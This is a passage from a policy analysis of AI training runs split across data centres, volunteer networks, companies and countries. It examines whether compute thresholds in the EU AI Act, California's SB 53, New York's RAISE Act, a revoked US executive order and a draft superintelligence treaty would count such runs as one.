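Covenant-72B was trained with somewhat less compute than the two centrally trained models. It matched them on MMLU but scored a few points lower on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning for conversation, it scored higher than both on competition mathematics (26.3%, against 19.1% for K2) but much lower than K2 on simpler word problems (63.9%, against 79.0%).

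This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models learned from different text. Covenant-72B also finished with a short phase on selected material that included instructions, code and mathematics. Better data can hide a drop in performance caused by splitting the run. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Measuring the drop would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster, as Charles and colleagues did at smaller sizes.

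Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, although it used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The version tested was an early one from an unfinished project, so its score is weak evidence of what the method can achieve. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1 was roughly as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another developer trained centrally with similar compute.

Other models have also improved. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, compares Covenant-72B to something you would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. For regulators concerned with the most capable models, internet-based training was still at least two years behind in March 2026.

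It is also not the best way to produce a large open model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing capacity donated by the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and was due to be trained on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B, which was trained by 70 paid contributors.

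### Company runs

In 2025 NVIDIA published the clearest measurement of a large model training at two distant sites. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4, which has 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data centre. They then put half of the chips in Ashburn, about 1,000 km away. The chips achieved 51% of their theoretical speed at the single site and 49% when split between the two, a slowdown of about 4%.

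The sites exchanged gradients at every step, as in ordinary data-parallel training, rather than using DiLoCo or a similar method. Each site first combined the gradients from its own chips, so only the combined result had to travel between sites. The software also sent the data in chunks while the chips kept computing.

Nvidia measured speed but doesn't give total compute. If the chips were H100s, 100 days at that speed would total about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put the whole run over the EU's threshold, although each half, at 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be under it. An installation of 3,072 chips is small by industry standards.

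Google and OpenAI have said less about their multi-site runs, even though these produced commercial models. OpenAI's known example is GPT-4.5, while Google used several data centres in 2023 to train Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the first Gemini generation. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips used for Gemini 2.5 from the likely compute, and suspects that they filled two to four buildings, possibly all on one campus in New Albany. If they were all on one campus, it's debatable whether the run was multi-site. A legal definition that refers to "data centres" would have to specify whether two buildings on the same campus count as one data centre or two.

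More recent construction covers longer distances:

- Google has three campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha, and another about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, expected them to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.
- Microsoft has connected its large data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to work as one system, as GeekWire reports. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* adds that the company laid about 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year, and that the network linking the sites is reserved for AI.

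All of these sites are in the United States. A national regulator could inspect each of them and require a single company to report its total compute. Such a regulator would be more troubled by the run that Core Automation reportedly carried out in November 2026, which used two clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. The clusters were almost certainly in different countries, since that distance is more than a third of the way around the Earth. However, a regulator couldn't determine from the distance alone whether the run came near a compute threshold.

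### Why companies split runs

Electricity is the main reason, but "not enough power" covers several different problems, which Epoch AI's study describes for the United States. In some places, power stations sit idle most of the year because the grid has to be able to meet rare peaks in demand. The study cites an estimate that new data centres could use 76 gigawatts of this spare capacity if they cut back for about 22 hours a year. But the capacity is scattered, and the best single location in Epoch's list, a gas plant in Maryland, has about 800 megawatts to spare.

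Elsewhere, developers struggle to get a grid connection or a contract with a utility. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and substations for one very large customer, because demand for AI might fall or the customer might go bankrupt. Several smaller customers in different regions are easier to replace. A company with a network of sites can also add another later, whereas a single campus can run out of room.

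Hardware gives developers a second set of reasons to train across sites. Nvidia mentions cooling and floor space. The chips that start-ups like Prime Intellect can afford are in many places because they belong to many owners. A large company may also want to keep using older chips at other locations instead of retiring them, which it can do with training methods that handle mixed hardware.

However, a split run has more connections that can fail, more complicated software and separate permits for every location. A new training technique might also need more communication than long-distance links can provide. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the biggest single sites they can and to split runs only when they cannot get enough power at one site. Some may not reach that point for a while. The developer Crusoe says it designed a campus in Wyoming to grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts.

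A company that splits a run for ordinary reasons will have records of them, such as a refused grid application or a lease on old chips, which it could show to an official who asked why the run was in four places.

### Can internet-based training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training runs were roughly 1,000 times larger and growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up around mid-2031, but Epoch doubts that it will.

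The doubt about larger runs is whether the available techniques will work together, not whether there is enough bandwidth. With ordinary data-parallel training, a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train over a typical home connection, which can upload about 60 megabits a second. But INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques for reducing communication. Epoch calculates that sending fewer bits and fewer values would have allowed a model eight times as large over the same connections. Because the best amount of training text grows with the model, that would take 64 times the compute. Sending updates during computation would allow another factor of four. Together, these gains would raise INTELLECT-1's compute to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. Nobody has tested all of the techniques together at that scale, and Epoch expects some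 of them to fail.

Having many contributors would also make training less efficient. Epoch estimates that going from one copy of the model to eight wastes a third of the compute. (This is higher than the 20% given earlier, probably because Epoch compares eight copies with DiLoCo on one copy, which performs better than data-parallel training.) If efficiency fell by a third with every further eightfold increase, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a central one. Since a run threshold counts all operations, including wasted ones, such a run could reach 10^26 FLOP and produce a model that a central developer could have trained with less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

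What Epoch really doubts is that these projects can get hold of enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents when it made the estimate, and the largest data centre had about 300,000, so in principle there is a huge amount of hardware outside the biggest sites. To guess how much of it a network could attract, Epoch looks at two precedents:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. In 100 days that would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's.
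- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 30 times California's threshold.

Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a very good guide to how far such runs could grow. Folding@home's volunteers ran separate simulations on ordinary computers, which didn't have to hold a large model or synchronise with each other. Bitcoin miners bought machines that can only mine, because mining was profitable. Bitcoin shows how much money a decentralised network can attract when it offers a reliable profit, but training a model that anyone can download for free doesn't obviously offer one.

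Developments since that study point to slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, which is growth of about 5 times a year, no faster than the frontier. This table shows when internet-based training would pass each run threshold if it grew from Covenant-72B at either rate:

| Run threshold | Covenant-72B is below it by | At 20 times a year | At 5 times a year |
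|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty, 10^24 | 2 times | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| EU, 10^25 | 21 times | March 2027 | Early 2028 |
| California, 10^26 | 208 times | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Both dates in the first row have passed, apparently without any internet-based run reaching 10^24 FLOP. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one big project could return growth to the faster path. For example, BlockEden.xyz reports that the blockchain company Gensyn claimed in April 2026 to have more than 5,000 H100-equivalents on its network. If all of them worked on one model for 100 days at 40% efficiency, they would pass the EU's threshold. But the figure is Gensyn's own, and its network is a marketplace where customers buy computing for separate jobs.

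Even Prime Intellect has not trained all its models over the internet. Its INTELLECT-2 project used a distributed network for reinforcement learning, in which the computers that generated attempts did four fifths of the computation and those that updated the model did the rest. For the larger INTELLECT-3, the company used a centralised cluster.

### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

In its other study, Epoch AI considers how large a run a rich company could carry out using its own data centres and fibre. The scenario is a 10-gigawatt run, about what Epoch AI expects the largest clusters to need by 2030. The data centres would stand next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them.

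The cluster would have about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days at 30% efficiency, it could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 500 times California's threshold and 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest run known when Epoch wrote. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

Epoch deliberately made the test hard by assuming ordinary data-parallel training, with an exchange after every step. The calculation goes like this:

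1. Beyond a certain size, larger batches of text stop helping much. Epoch puts that point at 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps.
2. To finish in 100 days, each step can last at most 4.8 seconds.
3. To lose no more than 5% of the time, the sites have to complete each exchange in about a quarter of a second.
4. Light takes 24 milliseconds to get around the ring.
5. That leaves enough time to send the gradients if each link carries 6 million Gbit/s.

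This bandwidth is about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. On land, it would still cost little compared with the buildings and chips. Epoch estimates $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches, against about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips. In the worst case, the run would take five days longer than at a single site.

The same design wouldn't work across an ocean with existing cables. A developer with sites on two continents would have to use a smaller model or exchange data less often, as DiLoCo does. With compressed exchanges every 100 steps, the four-country run from the first section needs only a few Gbit/s, a small fraction of an undersea cable's capacity.

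Splitting a run this large would not bring it under a threshold. The smallest of the 23 sites has 300 megawatts, or 3% of the total, and would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP by itself, which is 15 times California's limit. When a company splits a run because no single place has enough electricity, the parts are likely to be very large too. Only runs that modestly exceed a threshold would fall below it when divided, and most of these would fit in one data centre.

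### Who could split a frontier-scale run today?

The biggest companies could spread a training run across several countries, but they have no technical need to for a run like the four-country example. Epoch AI estimates the useful training speed of Microsoft's Atlanta site at about 3 × 10^20 operations a second, so that site alone could perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. If a company of this size spread such a run over four countries, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

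Smaller companies, and states that own chips, have more use for splitting a run. The four-country run is 1/250 the size of Epoch's 10-gigawatt design. Scaling that design down in proportion gives about 40 megawatts and $600 million of chips, or 10 megawatts and $150 million in each country. (This assumes newer chips and lower precision than the earlier figure of 14,500 H100s per country.) Many governments and cloud companies could afford that, if they could buy the chips. Four of them could pool their computers for a run that none could do quickly alone, and the Nemotron-4 test and Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions suggest that a competent team could do the engineering. But nobody has publicly shown that it works at 2 × 10^26 FLOP across borders with low-communication methods.

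Volunteer networks are far too small for a run like the four-country one. Covenant-72B's network performed about 7 × 10^16 useful operations a second, judging by the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report. Epoch's estimate for the same network was 13 times higher, but it doesn't fit those figures. At that speed, the four-country run would take more than 90 years. Finishing it in 100 days would need about 340 times as many chips, and if each group of eight still trained its own copy of the model, there would be nearly 6,000 copies to merge.

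A network like this can also break up. In April 2026 Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, took the company out of Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Dare accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of exerting control over a network that was supposed to have no one in charge. If that is true, a regulator who wanted to stop a run could have contacted Steeves. The run also depended on an ordinary company, Cloudflare, which stored the contributors' updates. But according to BlockEden.xyz, after Covenant AI left, other participants restarted its three projects from the public code. An order against the organiser might therefore have interrupted the work without ending it.

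A run at Covenant-72B's speed would take more than four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but less than six months to reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24. The network would need to grow a good deal before European officials had to worry about it. A treaty with a limit as low as 10^24 would have to deal with volunteer networks from the start, as well as with companies and states.

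## Does present law treat a run split across countries as one?

In most cases, present law treats a split run as one if a single organisation is in charge. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all apply their thresholds to the compute used in the whole training run, so a developer that trained one model in four countries couldn't avoid these laws by showing that each hosted only a quarter of the work. However, a company could have got below the cluster threshold in US Executive Order 14110 by spreading the same chips among several data centres.

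| Rule | What it counts | Limit | The four-country run, with one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train the model | 10^25 FLOP | 20 times the limit |
| California, SB 53 | Compute used to train the model | 10^26 FLOP | Twice the limit |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, for models with a link to New York | 10^26 FLOP | Twice the limit, if there is a link |
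| Executive Order 14110, models (revoked) | Compute used to train the model | 10^26 FLOP | Twice the limit |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Capacity of linked machines in one data centre | 10^20 operations per second | Each site at about a seventh of the limit |

The laws are much less clear about who has to comply when several organisations share a run.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes a model is that capable if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is over 10^25 FLOP. The phrase doesn't refer to a place, a machine or an owner. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among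 the activities whose computation counts towards the total.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the details. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it says it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

Its general rule is that a developer should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating the parameters. This resembles the advice in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research centre (not the 2024 paper of the same name). The study recommended including compute by default and listing specific exceptions.

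All four sites in the example contribute to the parameters of the final model, so all of their compute counts. This is true even if the sites are treated as holding four different models between exchanges. When a developer makes a model by merging or averaging the parameters of others, the guidelines count the compute that trained each of them. The Commission was probably thinking of people who blend finished models, but the wording also fits what DiLoCo does at the end of every round.

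The guidelines let developers calculate a run's total compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. The same method works for several sites, and a site that joined for only a few weeks would add the compute it did in those weeks.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This margin won't matter for the four-country run, but it could for a run near the threshold whose organiser has to rely on other companies' figures.

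Reinforcement learning is also easy to spread between sites, and the guidelines count more than the compute used for parameter updates. A developer that generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. A model's attempts at a task seem to count as such data, so a site that only generates attempts would still add to the total. The Commission uses a narrower count for its lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, above which it generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose. That count includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and the guidelines don't explain whether generating attempts qualifies.

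The exceptions may be a bigger problem than the treatment of separate sites. Developers don't have to count failed experiments, safety tests, the training of auxiliary models such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning, or the training of the "teacher" in distillation. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm article from before the guidelines, Harned suggested that a company could train a teacher above the EU limit, keep it out of Europe, and sell a smaller student trained below the limit. The guidelines support that reading of the compute rule, although the compute used to generate the teacher's text for the student does count unless the text is public. Harned also doubted the plan would work, because the Act has other ways of identifying a highly capable model. The Commission can designate a model that is under the threshold.

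A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before they begin the main pretraining run. The organiser of the four-country run would know from its plan that the total was 2 × 10^26, so the duty to notify could arise before any site had passed 10^25, or even before training began.

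That duty falls on the model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Because the duty comes from supplying the model in Europe, a provider can't avoid it by training elsewhere. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models used only inside a company may fall under the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

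The EU AI Act's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. The EU amended the Act in July, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the threshold.

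### California and New York

In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a *frontier developer* as a person who has trained such a model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train it.

The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and then 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be over the limit, at 1.2 × 10^26. This would be true even if the two stages took place in different countries, because neither definition mentions location. Since intending to use the compute is enough, the organiser of the four-country run would be a frontier developer from the start.

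SB 53, however, has no guidance on merged models like the Commission's. Suppose a developer trains two models separately, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, then averages them once, which takes almost no compute. Under the EU guidelines, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, the total would depend on whether training the second model counts as part of a "material modification" of the first, which the definitions don't settle.

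A DiLoCo run is harder to present as several models. The copies start out identical, and the four-country run would merge them about 8,600 times in 100 days, assuming 10-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps. It would be strange to call that more than one training run. Still, a developer could argue otherwise more easily in California than in Europe.

New York's RAISE Act originally took a different approach, defining large developers by what they spent on compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A company had to have spent over $100 million in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

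The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word. But it adds two provisions that matter for split runs:

- A "person" can be a joint venture, a syndicate or a "group of persons acting in concert", as well as a single company. The California section has no definition of "person".
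- The law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State.

If one of the four sites were in New York, the developer would have done part of the work there, so the law would apply to the model. The threshold would then apply to all 2 × 10^26 FLOP, not just New York's quarter. This drafting is useful because it requires the local connection the state needs to justify applying its law, without limiting the count to local compute.

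California's definitions don't include a territorial test, so they don't exclude part of a run because of where it took place. But they also leave unclear how far the law reaches a foreign developer with no office, site or customers in the state. Lawyers would have to look for that answer elsewhere in state and federal law.

### Rules tied to a building

Besides setting a capacity limit, the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 applied only to machines in a single data centre with networking of 100 Gbit/s, as Harned describes.

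The four-country run fails the location test because its machines are in four data centres. It also fails the capacity test, since each site's 14,500 H100s could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second. Even all 58,000 chips in one building would reach only 5.8 × 10^19, so by taking 100 days over the run, the developer could have stayed under the cluster threshold without splitting it.

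Splitting the run would have made a difference to a developer who wanted to finish faster. At 40% efficiency, a cluster exactly at the limit needs 58 days to perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP. To finish sooner at one site, the developer would need a cluster over the limit. Each cluster could be well below the limit if the same chips were divided among four sites.

Removing the words "single data centre" would only partly solve this. Harned notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, dropped them but kept the 100 Gbit/s condition. Sites that exchange full gradients over fast dedicated fibre might then count as one cluster. The four-country run needs only about 3.5 Gbit/s with compressed exchanges every 100 steps, so its sites would still count as separate. A minimum network speed therefore excludes the low-communication runs that are easiest to spread across borders.

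Harned correctly inferred that new methods might let companies train frontier models without triggering rules on clusters. But Harned also wrote that the order's 10^26 limit for models applied only to training on a cluster of this kind, which seems too broad. Harned cited section 4.2(c)(iii), which was about models that could help with cyberattacks. The general duty to report large models was in section 4.2(b)(i), where the limit didn't depend on the type of cluster. A company that split a run would have avoided the cluster report but would still have had to report the model.

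In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting rules under the order in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, "covered U.S. persons" would have had to report every quarter if they were developing advanced models or had large computing clusters. The scope depended on who was reporting, so if four foreign companies each hosted a quarter of a run, the proposal might have covered none of them. The order's revocation four months later removed the proposal's main legal basis, although the Commerce Department had also relied on the Defense Production Act.

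### Two companies training one model

Suppose two companies share the four-country run equally. Each pays for two sites and contributes 10^26 FLOP, and both get the finished model.

In the EU the total is still 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because the threshold applies to the model. The only question is who the provider is. The Commission says that when a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the consortium itself. If one company has the other develop the model on its behalf and then releases it, the first company is the provider.

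The guidelines don't cover the case where two equal partners train a model without a coordinator and each releases it under its own brand. Each has arguably developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name, so both seem to meet the definition of a provider. A regulator would probably want to treat both as providers, since otherwise each could claim that the other was responsible.

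Making the coordinator responsible could also limit the fine, because the partners could set up a new company with almost no turnover to coordinate the run. If the Commission looked only at that company's turnover, the maximum fine would be €15 million, while the chips alone could cost $600 million by the earlier estimate.

California's definition is much harder to apply. The jointly trained model is clearly a frontier model, because it used twice the limit of 10^26 FLOP. But a frontier developer is a person who has used enough compute to exceed the limit, and each partner contributed exactly 10^26 FLOP, which doesn't exceed it. On a narrow reading, each company used only the compute it contributed, so neither is a frontier developer and nobody owes any duties for the model. On a broader reading, each company used the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because it took part in the joint run and received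 a model that depended on all of it. I would be surprised if the legislature intended the narrow reading, but the text allows it.

New York's wording avoids this problem. A joint venture or a group acting in concert is a single "person", so the partners together have used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and are a frontier developer. The Act doesn't explain how they should divide the work of complying, or which of them the state should pursue if they don't comply. The heavier duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was over $500 million in the previous year. If the group is the developer, it is also unclear whether its revenue means the partners' combined revenue or only what the joint project earned.

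The answer also depends on whether the partners are governments. New York's list consists of private bodies and ends with any other "nongovernmental organization" or group, so four governments that pooled their computers would probably fall outside it. The EU definition of a provider, by contrast, expressly includes public authorities and agencies.

### Subsidiaries in different countries

A company might instead own the four sites through four subsidiaries, each performing 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is an ordinary way to run an international business and may have nothing to do with avoiding a threshold.

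In the EU, splitting a training run among a company's subsidiaries can change who has to comply, but not whether anyone does. If the parent has its subsidiaries develop the model and releases it under its own name, the parent is the provider. If a subsidiary releases it instead, that subsidiary is probably the provider, but the model's total training compute is the same.

Under SB 53, an "affiliate" is a company that controls another, is under its control, or shares an owner with it. The law adds affiliates together for the $500 million revenue test, but not for the compute test. A lawyer for the company could argue that the legislature deliberately left affiliates out of the compute test, so each subsidiary's compute should be counted separately, at half the limit.

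The better argument is that the parent "initiated the training" by planning the run, and intended to use all 2 × 10^26 FLOP. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, few people would doubt that the computing counts as the developer's, even though it doesn't own the chips. A parent that gets its computing from subsidiaries is in much the same position. But a regulator would have to find evidence in contracts and internal plans that the parent was in charge. In New York, the regulator could also argue that the subsidiaries were acting in concert.

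### A network with no owner

In practice, internet-based runs have an organiser, which is the obvious provider under the EU guidelines. For example, Covenant AI coordinated the training of Covenant-72B. That training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models but far below the threshold for systemic risk. Consilience also falls between the two thresholds, while INTELLECT-1 is just under the lower one.

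Runs of this size can therefore already bring duties in Europe, if someone places the model on the market there. The duties are modest. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and meets the other conditions, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. (Consilience might escape even these. The Commission makes an exception for models that pass 10^23 but can't competently do a wide range of tasks, and the tested version did no better than guessing on academic questions.)

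If a network really had no coordinator, the Commission could fall back on treating the collaboration itself as the provider. That might work in theory, but the collaboration would have no address, no bank account and nobody authorised to respond on its behalf. The Commission could also look for whoever first published the finished model. But to count as a provider, that person must have developed the model or had it developed, and someone who contributed one computer out of thousands could reasonably deny having done either. The network could also argue that it was not supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", as the EU's definition of making a model available requires.

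A network could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without any contributor using more than a tiny fraction of that. Unless someone had organised the run, there might be no "frontier developer" under California law.

New York would have to show that the contributors were acting in concert. People who knowingly train the same model for a share of the reward might qualify, but they might also be strangers who follow a program's rules and compete for payment. Even if the state succeeded, the network would probably earn less than $500 million a year, too little to count as a large frontier developer. It would then have to publish a basic report when it released the model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers.

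### Continuing from another developer's model

A run can also be split over time. One developer trains a model and publishes the parameters, and another developer, who may never have spoken to the first, downloads them and continues training.

The Commission treats later work by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, so all of the compute counts. Anyone else who modifies the model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose this figure because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly.

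If the outsider doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. The figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

These rules can have odd results. Suppose the original developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. A third of that is about 2.7 × 10^24:

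| The second developer adds | Does it know the original figure? | Combined compute | Is it a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 1.05 × 10^25 | No |
| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | No, and it can't estimate it | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The combined compute is over the 10^25 threshold in every row. Under the guidelines, a second developer that is a provider should count the compute used to train the parameters it started from, so it would have to treat the model as one with systemic risk. In the middle row, the second developer isn't a provider and the original developer's model is under the threshold, so nobody has the stricter duties even though the combined compute is over it. The last row differs only in what the second developer knows.

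The Commission has ways to deal with this. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the test is ultimately whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk changed significantly. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. But in both cases it must first notice the model, whereas a compute threshold is supposed to make developers come forward.

The guidelines also don't explain how to apply the threshold when developers take turns improving one model, as participants did in the Teutonic competition. Each developer could compare the compute it adds with that of the first version or the latest one. If the latest version is the right comparison, three developers in a row could each add slightly less than a third and together more than double the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

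California's law has a simpler gap in the same situation. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 may well make it a frontier model, since the definition includes both the original run and later modifications. But neither company has itself used more than 10^26 FLOP, so on a plain reading neither is a frontier developer. New York's law has the same gap unless the two companies acted in concert, and a company that merely downloads a public model hasn't acted in concert with its developer.

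One argument for leaving such companies alone is that a business that makes a small change to a public model shouldn't have to answer for everything the original developer did. Some state laws therefore base duties on the change itself. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, Colorado's SB 205 extends a developer's duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system. This avoids adding up compute from different companies, but it is harder to check whether a change is substantial than whether compute exceeds a set number.

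Both states have a regular opportunity to revise their definitions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). From 2028, New York's new AI office must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act.

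## What if some of the sites lie outside an agreement?

No international agreement limiting training compute is in force. If governments made one, a developer could still put some of its sites in countries that hadn't joined. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so those countries would need some other legal ground to act on computing done elsewhere.

Governments have talked about AI without agreeing on limits. AI was at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US then announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The two presidents met again in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according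 to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Earlier in the year, both countries had declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

The Council of Europe has drawn up a binding treaty on AI, but it sets no compute limit. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, it also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for general use, which would normally include a training run.

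*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules and then expand them into international ones. Under that approach, most countries would be outside the arrangement at first.

### The most detailed proposal

The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP mentioned earlier comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty in fifteen articles, with the United States and China in charge. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. These are its main limits:

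| What it covers | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below those limits | 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and monitoring |
| A cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a registered, monitored facility |

The cluster limit is very low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that that many chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Each site in the four-country example has about 900 times as many chips.

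The draft's definitions handle distributed training fairly well, although it has no separate rule for adding up sites. A "training run" is any process that optimises a model's parameters, wherever it happens. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition would cover the four sites in the example even if their links were too slow to meet the bandwidth test.

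The draft also restricts research on distributed training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. That could slow improvements to these methods, but researchers have already published DiLoCo and many of its successors.

The draft is less clear about companies and citizens abroad. A party must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct a run above the limit, but the training article doesn't specify whether this includes a company's operations in another country. The article on research is more explicit and forbids parties to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by providing chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and they want all three states to be responsible. But a huge training run that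 uses well-known methods may not count as research. A drafter could close this gap by repeating the ban on assistance in the training article.

### Moving sites out of reach

Suppose the parties add up only the compute on their own soil. The organiser of the four-country run could then lower the count by moving sites into non-parties:

| Sites in non-parties | Compute in parties | Over a limit of 10^24? | Over a limit of 10^26? |
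|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| One | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Two | 10^26 | Yes | No, exactly at the limit |
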